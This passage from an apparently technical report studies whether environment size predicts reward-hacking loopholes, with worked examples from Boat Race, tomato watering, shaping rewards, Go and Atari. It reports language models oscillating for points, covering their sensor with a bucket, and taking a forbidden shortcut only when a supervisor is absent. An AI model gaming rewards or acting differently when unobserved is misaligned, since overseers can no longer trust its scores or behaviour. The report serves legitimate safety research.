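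Using a base policy as the threshold leaves out exploits that inflate the score without making the work worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a prompt change that raised a language-model judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Because true performance did not fall, the base-policy definition would not count this as hacking, although the score would badly mislead anyone relying on it. One could instead set a threshold on the gap between proxy and true return, but Wahi points out that the gap can be large without any loophole. For example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant still ranks everything correctly.

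An auditor therefore has to choose the threshold according to the harm that matters, and use the same threshold for every environment being compared. Under this report's definition of a loophole, a reasonable rule is to count a behaviour only if its proxy return is at least as high as that of doing the task as intended and its true return is lower by a stated margin. This rule does not specify when two behaviours count as the same loophole.

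### Policies, kinds of behaviour and defects

One could count the policies that exploit the environment, the kinds of behaviour they produce, or the defects that let those behaviours earn reward. These give very different totals, and the number of exploiting policies is almost guaranteed to grow with |S|.

For the six-state robot, 162 policies, or two in nine, shut the camera at once and leave it shut. If the mess has 21 levels instead of three, the number rises to about 2.4 × 10¹⁹, but the proportion stays the same. A policy has to specify an action for every state, including states that the exploit never visits, so each unvisited state multiplies the number of exploiting policies by |A|. In a study that counted policies, size would therefore predict reward hacking extremely well, but only because of this multiplication.

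Counting faulty entries in the reward table has a similar problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the existence of a state and action whose proxy reward is far above the true reward. The six-state robot and the version with 21 levels of mess each have one loophole, but the first has 6 such combinations out of 18 and the second has 60 out of 126.

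Counting kinds of behaviour is closer to how people describe exploits. The six-state robot has three kinds: shutting the camera at once, cleaning once and then shutting it, and flickering the shutter. But someone has to decide how finely to divide them, since waiting in the dark and scrubbing uselessly in the dark could be one kind or two. The number of kinds can also grow with the state space. With 21 levels of mess and ten steps, the robot can clean zero to nine times before it shuts the camera, which makes ten versions of much the same exploit.

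Defects are the best unit for testing whether size predicts loopholes, and the practical way to count them is by repairs. Two exploits use the same loophole if the smallest repair that stops one also stops the other, provided that the repair doesn't reduce the reward for honest behaviour. Without that condition, setting every reward to zero would count as a repair for any environment. The method still involves judgement, because an exploit may have several possible repairs, which may stop different sets of other exploits. Auditors can at least publish the repairs they used so that others can check the count.

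Software security already counts the configurations that trigger a vulnerability separately from the distinct vulnerabilities they trigger. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find vulnerabilities in mobile apps, reports 77 such configurations, which together triggered only 19 distinct vulnerabilities out of a reference set of 24.

### Boat Race by hand

Boat Race, a miniature of Coast Runners, is small enough for a complete count. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes it in a set of simple environments for testing the safety of learning agents. The boat can move up, down, left or right, and it stays put if a wall blocks it. It earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and it loses 1 point every step. A run lasts 100 steps. The true return is the boat's net clockwise progress around the track.

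*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reproduces the board in text. It is a 5 × 5 square with walls around the edge and one in the middle, which leaves a ring of eight cells. The middle cell on each side of the ring has an arrow pointing clockwise, and the corners are plain. The boat starts in the top left corner. Its position determines what can happen next, so there are eight states (|S| = 8). There are four actions (|A| = 4).

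A clockwise lap takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points, or 0.5 per step. The boat can also enter one arrow tile, step back to the corner behind it, and repeat. Each round trip takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, again 0.5 per step, with no net progress. Each of the four arrow tiles allows one such oscillation. From the starting corner, the lap and the nearest oscillation produce the same sequence of rewards (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on) and the same total of 50 points, so an agent that maximizes only proxy reward has no reason to prefer racing.

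In every cell, one action moves the boat clockwise, one moves it anticlockwise and two run it into a wall. This is enough to classify all 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic policies. Exactly one makes the boat sail laps in the intended direction, and 5,461 leave it in one of the four rewarded oscillations.

Changing the length of the ring, the number of arrows or the reward rule gives the following:

| Version | States | Lap, points per step | Oscillation, points per step | Oscillations that pay |
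|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Longer ring, four arrows | 16 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Longer ring, eight arrows | 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Original ring, 3 points charged for each backward crossing | 8 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

With 16 cells and four arrows, a lap earns 12 points and loses 16. In a run of 100 steps, racing now loses 25 points while oscillating can still earn 50, so an agent that was indifferent between them has a strong reason to oscillate. If the arrows are again at the centre of each side, the number of deterministic policies that end in an oscillation that earns points rises from 5,461 to 84,215,045, but there are still four kinds of oscillation. Doubling the arrows as well restores the earnings from racing and gives eight kinds of oscillation, so the number of kinds depends on the number of arrows, not the number of cells.

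The last version deducts 3 points whenever the boat moves backwards off an arrow tile into the cell behind. An oscillation then earns 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 points per round trip. More elaborate detours also lose points, because a boat that returns to its starting cell without completing a lap has crossed each arrow as often backwards as forwards, so the 3s cancel and only the step penalties remain. This one repair stops all four oscillations and leaves the lap's reward unchanged, so Boat Race has one loophole by this count. The repair does not change |S| or |A|.

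Leike and colleagues trace the problem to a reward that is not "potential shaped". Potential shaping gives every state a value and rewards the agent for changes in that value, so the agent loses as much by undoing progress as it gained by making it. The penalty for moving backward applies this idea to any movement short of a full lap.

The repaired race is still hackable under the strict definition by Skalse and colleagues. A boat that stops on the first arrow tile has moved one cell and collected 3 points. A boat that has a 60% chance of moving two cells and a 40% chance of never leaving the start averages 1.2 cells but only 1.8 points from the arrow. These disagreements between progress and points never amount to a full cell of progress, so a threshold of one cell removes them all.

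The loophole in the original race is also easy to find. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained on the proxy reward finds it without help, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model stepping on and off a single tile.

### Estimating what a search missed

When there are too many policies to classify individually, the count has to come from a search. The search may miss some loopholes, so the number it confirms is a lower bound.

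How far the bound falls short depends on how rare the exploits are. In the six-state robot, 12 random policies give a 95% chance of hitting at least one best-scoring exploit. With the five-press code on the shutter, it takes 727 random attempts to reach the same chance. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) studies the general problem of hitting every vulnerable region of a model by random sampling. Less probable regions take more samples to hit, but one sample can hit several regions where they overlap.

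A fixed search budget can bias a study of whether environment size predicts loopholes. If exploits are rarer in large environments, the same number of attempts will miss more loopholes there, so those environments will look safer than they are. This could hide a real link between size and loopholes, while counting policies would make a link appear where there is none.

Two independent searches can be used to estimate how many loopholes both missed. Suppose one team finds 12 loopholes and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's loopholes. If its search was independent, it probably found about half of all the loopholes, so the total is probably about 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 / 6. The teams found 16 different loopholes between them, which leaves about four undiscovered.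 Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals from one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. The estimate is rough when the teams find so few loopholes, and the formula gives no answer when they find none in common.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies a wider set of ecological methods to software testing, treating each test as a catch and each thing it reveals as a species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to use the rarely seen species to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. The simplest estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 200 training runs each end in one exploit, and five loopholes appear in only one run each, the chance that the next run uncovers a new loophole is about 5/200, or 2.5%.

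*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) checked this estimate on artificial populations of defects, where the true probability was known. On average, the estimate was never too low. In one case it was 29.3% when the true probability was 27.7%. But because it estimates the probability of discovering a new loophole, it can be small even when many loopholes remain, if each is very hard to find. It also applies only to further searching of the same kind, so a stronger agent might quickly find a new loophole.

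Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because searchers tend to share blind spots. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compares ten tools that look for passwords and other credentials exposed by web applications. All ten tools missed 27 of the 194 known credentials, which were found only by manual analysis. Two teams that both train agents and watch for odd behaviour will likewise tend to find the same easy loopholes, and the large overlap will make the estimated total too low. Having one team train agents and the other read the code makes shared blind spots less likely, but if each method mostly finds loopholes that the other cannot, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

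## Small environments with many loopholes

Boat Race has only eight states and still has a loophole, so a small state space does not prevent loopholes. Even in a small environment, an agent may be able to collect the same reward repeatedly, fool its own sensor, or press a button the designer forgot about. The designer can also reward the right things in the wrong proportions.

### Rewards for going in circles

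In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded the agent whenever it moved towards the goal. According to *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a list on the forum LessWrong, the agent learned to ride in tiny circles near the start because they did not penalize it for riding away from the goal. The same list describes a similar problem with a soccer robot that David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded for touching the ball.

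The agent in the bicycle task had nine actions, each combining a twist of the handlebars with a shift of the rider's weight. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* lists the five readings the agent received while balancing, such as the angle of the handlebars and the tilt of the frame. The readings are continuous, but at the resolution the agent used there were 3,456 combinations. When riding to the goal, the agent also received the goal's direction. The same loophole can exist with only two states, "nearer" and "farther", if moving from farther to nearer earns a point and moving back has no penalty.

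Suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it moves toward a goal 1,000 metres away and loses nothing for moving away from it. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points in total. Riding in a circle two metres across earns 2 points per lap, so the circling agent matches that total after 500 laps and exceeds it with every further lap.

Extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal are called shaping rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which of them are safe to add. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add the reward

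F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. With no discounting (γ = 1), the agent receives the change in potential. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, an agent riding in a circle gains 2 points as it approaches the goal and loses 2 as it moves away.

With discounting, the total shaping reward over n steps is

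F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, because the first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. If the run continues indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. This depends only on the starting state, so every policy receives the same bonus and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential-based shaping gives an agent no advantage for standing still, although it can appear to in a reward log. With γ = 0.99 and a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal in metres, an agent that keeps its bicycle still 100 metres from the goal earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per step. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 100, the same shaping reward it would get by riding straight to the goal, where the potential is zero. By standing still, it also misses any reward for reaching the goal. If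 a run stops after a fixed number of steps, the last potential does not vanish, so an agent may gain slightly from ending in a good position. It can do this only once per run, even if it rides in circles.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other shaping reward may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment's transitions and rewards. Such rewards don't cause trouble in every environment, but Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to them, and Krakovna and colleagues give the same diagnosis for the green blocks in Coast Runners. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing all the changes of reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Neither the safe form nor the converse involves the number of states, and a single profitable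 loop violates the formula in an environment of any size.

### A bucket over the head

Potential shaping does not help when the agent can change the observations used to compute its reward. In the tomato-watering environment of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent waters plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The proxy reward is the number of plants that look watered, and the true reward is the number that are actually watered. When the agent stands in the cell that contains a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered.

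"AI Safety Gridworlds" describes the tomato-watering environment informally, with a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells and four actions, and leaves the exact rules to the code. The same loophole exists in a much smaller garden with three cells, two holding tomatoes and one holding the bucket. The agent can be in any of the three cells and each tomato is wet or dry, so there are 3 × 2² = 12 nominal states. If the agent waters the tomatoes by stepping back and forth between them, the one it is standing on is wet and the other has had one step in which to dry, so on average 1.97 tomatoes are wet. If it stays on the bucket, both tomatoes appear wet and it earns a reward of 2 per step.

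A ring of ten tomatoes, with the bucket in an eleventh cell, has 11 × 2¹⁰ = 11,264 nominal states. A gardener walking round the ring reaches each plant every ten steps and keeps about 8.75 of them wet, while using the bucket earns a reward of 10. This environment has nearly a thousand times as many states as the smaller version but still only one loophole. The reward for cheating has grown from 1.5% more than for honest watering to about 14% more, because it is harder to keep every plant wet.

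### One button too many

*Examples of AI's behaving badly* lists a case from 2013 involving a program that Tom Murphy had written to play Nintendo games. When the program was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused so that it would never lose.

The pausing loophole in Tetris does not depend on the size of the state space. The board has 200 squares, each full or empty, which gives about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ nominal arrangements, not counting the falling piece. The loophole would work equally well on a board with four squares, provided that losing is possible, pausing carries no penalty and a paused game is scored as not lost.

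The pause button adds one action and at most doubles the number of states, since each position can now be paused or running. A button that turned the music on and off would change both counts in the same way without creating a loophole. Size still matters a little, because a designer is more likely to overlook an action like this in a very long list. If there are only five or six actions, someone can go through them one at a time and ask what happens if the agent presses nothing else.

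### Good things in the wrong proportions

A reward can rank every situation correctly and still give the wrong policy the highest total. In 2023, Serena Booth and colleagues asked reinforcement learning experts to design rewards for a gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty. Some of the rewards were flawed because the experts had judged how good each situation was by itself, whereas a learning algorithm maximises the total over a run.

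A worked version with invented numbers shows how this happens. The grid is 4 × 4, with food in one corner and water in the opposite corner, six moves away. The agent can move in four directions, eat or drink, so |A| = 6. It can eat only if it is not thirsty, and a meal keeps it fed for one step. On any step without a drink, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The 16 positions, two hunger states (hungry or fed) and two thirst states (thirsty or not) give 64 nominal states. Only 34 are reachable, because the agent can be fed only in the food corner.

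The true reward is 1 point for each step on which the agent is fed. To encourage drinking, the designer also gives a smaller reward w for each step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. This ranking is reasonable, since being fed is best, being ready to eat is second best, and being both hungry and thirsty earns nothing.

An agent that behaves as intended drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, and returns to the water. If it gets thirsty on the way to the food, it turns back. Over a long run, it is fed on about 34% of steps and hungry but not thirsty on about 33%, so it earns about 0.34 + 0.33w per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking never eats and earns w per step.

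With w = 0.4, the honest agent earns about 0.47 per step and the drinker 0.40. With w = 0.6, the honest agent earns 0.54 and the drinker 0.60. The loophole appears when w passes about 0.51, with the states, actions and transitions unchanged. Inspecting single states would not reveal it, because the three rewards are in the right order both below and above that threshold. The designer would have to work out how long the walk takes and how often thirst interrupts a meal.

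### Several loopholes in eight states

Each of these environments has one loophole, but a small environment can have many more. The boat in Boat Race can run into a wall in 16 ways, two in each cell. Suppose a programmer typed the reward table by hand and mistakenly entered 3 points for each of these collisions. A boat that hit a wall on every step would earn 3 − 1 = 2 points per step, four times as much as racing, and correcting one entry would leave the other fifteen. If each necessary repair counts as one loophole, the environment would have 17, including the original one, but still only eight states and four actions.

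If a single line of code had awarded 3 points for any collision, one correction would fix all sixteen, and the count would be two. The agent would face the same rewards in both cases. Only the way the designer wrote the rules would differ, and the number of states does not reflect that.

Size limits the number of possible mistakes of this kind. A table with one reward for each state and action has |S| × |A| entries, so at most 32 can be wrong in Boat Race. An auditor can also examine all of a small environment, so a loophole survives there only if nobody looked. This makes loopholes easier to find, but it does not mean that there were fewer of them to begin with.

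### Language models in nine tiny worlds

Leike and colleagues tested their gridworlds on agents that began with no knowledge. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, by Ömer Veysel Çağatan and Xuandong Zhao, converts nine of them to text and gives them to language models. The researchers tested four models over 100 episodes from five random seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode. At each step, the model received the grid as text characters, its last four observations and actions, and the four moves it could make. The prompt did not mention the goal or the reward.

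For the two environments that Leike's team built to show reward gaming, the average returns were:

| Model | Tomatoes, proxy | Tomatoes, true | Boat Race, proxy | Boat Race, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 24.07 | 48.42 |

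In tomato watering, both returns measure tomatoes, so the difference between them is meaningful. GPT-5-mini appeared to have watered almost four times as much as it really had. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had identical returns, which suggests it never used the bucket, and it did the most real watering.

The Boat Race figures are harder to interpret because the proxy return is measured in points and the true return in cells of progress. Fifty steps of perfect racing would earn 25 points and cover 50 cells, while fifty steps of oscillating would earn the same points but make no progress. Qwen3-235B-Thinking comes close to perfect racing, and GPT-5-mini falls well short of both. In one episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36. It mentioned the oscillation in its written reasoning but continued.

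Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking without training, which seems too strong. A model that sees no reward cannot be pursuing it, and one that moves the boat back and forth may just not know what to do. The tests do show that models can easily trigger a loophole by accident in a tiny environment. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true return from −9.06 to 21.96, so it had performed poorly partly because it didn't know the task. High true returns can also be accidental. In an environment with an off-switch, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on safety because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

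The training experiments are better evidence because the reward shaped the models' behaviour in them. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on four of the gridworlds, including Boat Race but not tomato watering. They used GRPO, which runs the model several times from the same start and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average.

At every size, the models learned to step back and forth on one arrow tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the proxy return settled at about 22 and the true return ended near 0, close to the 25 and 0 that perfect oscillation would give. The largest model's runs stopped before they had fully converged. Both models had started much worse on both measures. Before training, for example, the 7-billion model averaged a proxy return of about −24 points and a true return of about −23 cells. Training on the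 proxy therefore stopped the boats from going backwards but left them exploiting the loophole.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. They argue that the models are competent enough to find the nearest reward at once, so they never try a lap. That may well be true, but it can't be the whole explanation in Boat Race, because a lap and an oscillation earn the same proxy reward per step. A model that did try laps would have no reason to prefer them.

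Their other loophole case, the absent supervisor, suggests even more strongly that exploration is not the main problem. A shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The true reward always deducts 30 points for this, but the proxy reward does so only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* describes a version with a 4 × 5 grid, which has at most 40 combinations of position and supervisor presence. Without a supervisor, the shortcut earns 47 proxy points, while the long way round earns 41. The best policy for the proxy takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent, averaging 44 proxy points and 29 true points. The 14-billion model reached roughly 40 and 25. Two of the three 7-billion runs reached about 25 and 10, which is nearer to what an agent would earn by taking the shortcut every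 time (32 and 17). The larger model seems to have learned to avoid the shortcut under supervision, which raised its true return, while still taking it when the supervisor was absent.

The researchers also tried rewarding individual steps more precisely, prompting the models to explore, showing them ten past steps instead of two, and adding a bonus for randomness. None of these remedies stopped the models from settling on the exploit, though the researchers did not test every remedy in every environment. A larger bonus for randomness made the models incoherent.

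One failure in the same experiments shows why bad behaviour alone is a poor basis for counting loopholes. In an environment where the agent must cross an island, the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Drowning ends the episode, and with it the penalty of one point per step, so it scores better than wandering around lost. But the proxy and true rewards are identical in this environment, so it has no loophole. The models had learned the task badly, since reaching the goal earns far more than drowning.

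A loophole in a small environment can also go unused. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on Boat Race over 20 steps. With a plain prompt, both models raced properly in every run, although the loophole was available. When Claude was asked to reflect on its reward between rounds, its median true return fell from 20 to −10. The paper describes this as reward hacking, but Claude's proxy return also fell, from 10 to −5.

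### The objection that someone planted these loopholes

A fair objection is that the gridworlds contain loopholes because researchers put them there. Leike and colleagues say they designed the environments for that purpose. In the tomato garden, for example, the researchers deliberately included the bucket that the fictional designer failed to plan for.

The objection rules out using the nine gridworlds to estimate how common loopholes are in small environments. The proxy and true rewards differ in five of the nine (56%), but the researchers chose that proportion and could have built all nine with loopholes or none.

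Small size does not protect an environment from loopholes. One example is enough to show this, whether the loophole arose by design or by accident. The remaining four gridworlds strengthen the point because they have the same limit on grid size and the same four actions, but their proxy and true rewards are identical. Within the suite, whether an environment has a mismatch depends on a decision about the reward.

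Accidental cases show that competent people make such mistakes even when they are trying not to. Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a bicycle that reached its goal, and the points in Coast Runners were meant to help the boat finish the race. Boat Race deliberately copies the Coast Runners loophole, so its loophole was planted, but the mechanism first arose by accident. These cases are anecdotes, so they can't establish how often loopholes occur, and most of the environments aren't tiny. The bicycle has continuous dynamics, and Coast Runners and Tetris are full video games. The cases show that a loophole can have a simple mechanism, but not that accidental loopholes are common in environments with a few dozen states.

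Hungry-Thirsty comes closest to filling that gap. The researchers chose the environment, but the experts wrote the rewards and were trying to get them right. Researchers running such an exercise can record sound rewards as well as flawed ones and calculate the proportion that are flawed. That proportion describes designers working on one small environment. To learn how size affects it, someone would have to give similar experts the same task in a larger environment.

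## Large environments and why regular rules leave few loopholes

A larger environment gives its designer more chances to make a mistake only if it requires more decisions. A designer who fills in a reward table by hand decides separately about every state and action, so the number of decisions grows with the table. But if the designer writes ten rules that apply everywhere, there are only ten decisions to make, whether the environment has a hundred states or 10^170.

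### Separate entries and shared rules

Suppose a designer enters the outcome of every state-action pair separately, and each entry has a probability p of being wrong. The expected number of errors is p|S||A|. With p = 0.001, an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 errors on average, and one with a million states and 10 actions has 10,000. The actual number stays close to the average, with about 95% of such million-state environments having between 9,800 and 10,200 errors. If a fixed share of errors are loopholes and the rest are harmless, size predicts the number of loopholes very well.

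Now suppose that m shared rules generate all the transitions and rewards, and each rule has a probability q of being wrong. The expected number of faulty rules is mq, which doesn't contain |S| or |A|. With 20 rules and q = 0.05, it is always one:

| States (10 actions in each) | Expected errors, separate entries | Expected errors, 20 shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
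| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10^170 | 10^168 | 1 |

Environments built from shared rules still differ in how many of those rules are faulty. Among environments with 20 rules, about 36% would have no faulty rule, 38% would have one and 26% would have more than one. But a larger environment with 20 rules is no more likely than a smaller one to have more than one faulty rule.

A single wrong rule can affect a vast number of states. Suppose the cleaning robot works in a building with 30 rooms, each either clean or dirty, and its camera shutter is either open or shut. Ignoring the robot's position, there are 2³¹ states, or about 2.1 billion. The rule that awards a point when the camera detects no mess gives the wrong reward whenever the shutter is shut and at least one room is dirty, which is true of about 1.07 billion states. These states count as one loophole because one repair corrects them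 all.

Counting wrong state-action pairs instead of repairs would make size look like a good predictor even when shared rules generate everything. On average, one of the 20 rules is faulty and needs repair. If each rule governs an equal share of the pairs, that rule makes 5% of them wrong. In the million-state environment, that is 500,000 wrong pairs, fifty times as many as in the hand-written table.

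Most real environments lie in between, because larger ones tend to have more rules, and this is the basis of the best argument for size as a predictor. Suppose each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states and needs one new rule. There are then log₂|S| rules, and if each is faulty with probability q, the expected number of faulty rules is q log₂|S|. With q = 0.05, twenty features give about a million states and one expected fault, and forty features give about a trillion states and two. If every pair of features also needs a rule, much as Wang and Huang assume for pairs of tools, the expected numbers rise to 10.5 and 41. Size does help predict faults in such environments, but the expected number depends on the logarithm of size, and the relationship holds only while designers keep adding rules at the same rate.

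Nobody fills in ten million entries by hand, so the table model mainly fits small environments and the handmade parts of large ones. A role-playing game might have 2,000 quests, each with its own scripted reward. If one script in a thousand is faulty, the game has two faulty quests on average. This estimate depends on the number of quests, however many states the game has.

### Go and chess

Go is close to a pure case of shared rules. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, describe how to play it in one paragraph. Two players take turns to pass or to place a stone on an empty point. A placed stone removes any opposing group that no longer touches an empty point, and then any such group of the player's own colour. No move may recreate an earlier position, and two passes in a row end the game. They leave out scoring, which accounts for most of the differences between versions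 of the rules. The same paragraph serves for a board of any size, and they counted the legal positions exactly for every square board up to the standard 19 × 19:

| Board | Possible moves, including passing | Legal positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 5 | 57 |
| 5 × 5 | 26 | 4.1 × 10^11 |
| 9 × 9 | 82 | 1.0 × 10^38 |
| 13 × 13 | 170 | 3.7 × 10^79 |
| 19 × 19 | 362 | 2.1 × 10^170 |

Under these rules a game can reach every legal position from the empty board, so the last column gives the number of reachable positions. The nominal count for 19 × 19 is 3³⁶¹, but only about 1.2% of those arrangements are legal. The number of full states is larger than the number of positions because players may not repeat a position, so a state must also include which positions have already occurred. The 2 × 2 board has only 57 legal positions but 386,356,909,593 possible games.

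If someone had written 19 × 19 Go as a lookup table with one error per billion entries, the table would contain more than 10^163 errors. If Go is instead written as ten rules, including scoring, and each has a 1% chance of being faulty, the expected number of faulty rules is 0.1, regardless of board size.

The reward in Go is also easy to specify correctly, because a program can train on the result of the game, which is what its designer cares about. The proxy reward and the true reward are then the same, so no policy can raise one while lowering the other. Rewarding each captured stone would create a mismatch, because a player can capture many stones and still lose. That mismatch would exist on a 9 × 9 board as much as on a 19 × 19 one.

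Chess has far fewer positions than Go. *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Tromp, 2025) gives an estimate with a margin of error below 1%. Tromp and his collaborators drew two million positions at random from a set of about 8.7 × 10^45 that includes every legal one. For each position, they either found a game that led to it or proved that none could. Between 5% and 6% were legal.

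Size would predict more loopholes in Go than in chess, because Go has about 10^125 times as many positions. The number of rules would predict more in chess, which has more special cases, such as castling, *en passant* captures and pawn promotion. When winning is the only reward, neither game has an obvious loophole, so comparing them doesn't show which prediction is better. It does show that an environment can have both an enormous state space and a sound reward.

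Games like Go are imperfect evidence that regular rules leave few loopholes, because their rules have been tested for so long. Go is over 3,000 years old, and generations of players have had good reason to find gaps in its rules and close them. A designer who writes ten new rules this month should expect a much higher error rate per rule. In the model, loopholes depend on this rate multiplied by the number of rules, and the rate need not be low.

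### Weak players in a sound game

People have beaten superhuman Go programs with strange tricks that exploit flaws in the programs rather than loopholes in the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This strategy won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs.

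Every move in these games was legal, and the reward recorded the result correctly. KataGo's training rewarded wins, and KataGo lost, so it did not get a high proxy reward without the intended result. These games therefore do not show a reward loophole. The defect is in how KataGo evaluates ring-shaped groups, and fixing it requires changing KataGo.

That repair has proved difficult. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One trained KataGo on positions taken from the attack, another ran nine rounds of attack and defence, and the third used a different type of neural network. Newly trained opponents could still beat all three. Training KataGo on attack positions cut the original opponent's win rate to zero, but after further training that opponent won 92% of its games. Most of the successful attacks still used rings, which human novices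 can easily learn to defend against.

Size helps explain weaknesses of this kind. Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo must have weak spots because optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go. They estimate that the version they attacked had trained on about 57 million games. At 300 moves per game, that is roughly 17 billion positions, a tiny fraction of the 2.1 × 10^170 legal Go positions. Imperfect play is therefore almost certain in a large state space, but the size does not cause errors in the reward.

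Their other attack is a borderline case. It gets KataGo, playing without look-ahead search, to pass too early. The opponent then passes too, which ends the game, and wins on points although KataGo controls much more of the board. The game is scored under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a precise ruleset for computer Go, which give KataGo no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones were doomed and remove them before counting. KataGo was trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so by that standard it blundered. But if the designer's aim was to win as human players count a win, the scoring rule is a reward loophole, and it exists on a board of any size.

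Wang and colleagues stopped the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The opponent then lost all of its 1,000 games. But adding a special case to a regular system can create others, and the ban gave KataGo a new weakness. In some positions, whichever side plays next in a shared corner loses its stones there, so the right move is to pass. The modified KataGo had to play and lose its stones.

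Atari games show the same difference between a weak player and a faulty reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that when Breakout's paddle and ball were coloured red, one trained agent's score fell from 391 to 4, while another's fell only from 259 to 256. The colour change didn't alter the task or its reward, so the first agent's collapse came from a weakness in that agent rather than a fault in the reward.

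### Atari games with the same nominal size

Atari games are useful for comparison because researchers can run them all through one interface. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, trained agents on 61 games with the same screen format and the full set of 18 actions. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used eight games and gave their agents four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels. With 256 shades of grey, that input can take about 10^67,970 values in every one of the eight. Nominal size is constant across the games, so it cannot explain any difference between them. (Reachable size does vary, by large factors.)

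Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their agents with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network and keeps a weighted average of the versions that score best. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, the agents learned two ways to score without progressing through the levels. In one, the agent waits for an enemy to come close and then jumps off the edge. The enemy follows and dies, which earns the agent enough points to regain the lost life and repeat the cycle.

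The other exploit used a bug in Q*bert. The agent finished the first level and then hopped around, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the second level never started, and the score climbed to nearly a million points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. Even the network that had found the bug failed to trigger it in 22 of 30 test games. One of three long training runs averaged about 263,000 points, roughly what you would expect if eight of thirty games scored nearly a million. The other two averaged about 17,000 and 5,000, so an auditor who had trained only once could easily have missed the largest loophole in the study.

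Each of the eight games received the same number of training runs in the main comparison, so comparing them is more informative than collecting anecdotes. In Pong, the best runs won by the maximum of 21 points. In Breakout, the best agent dug a hole through one side of the wall and bounced the ball along the top, which is good play. In Seaquest, the agent sat at the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen, which is bad play because it could have scored more by surfacing for air.

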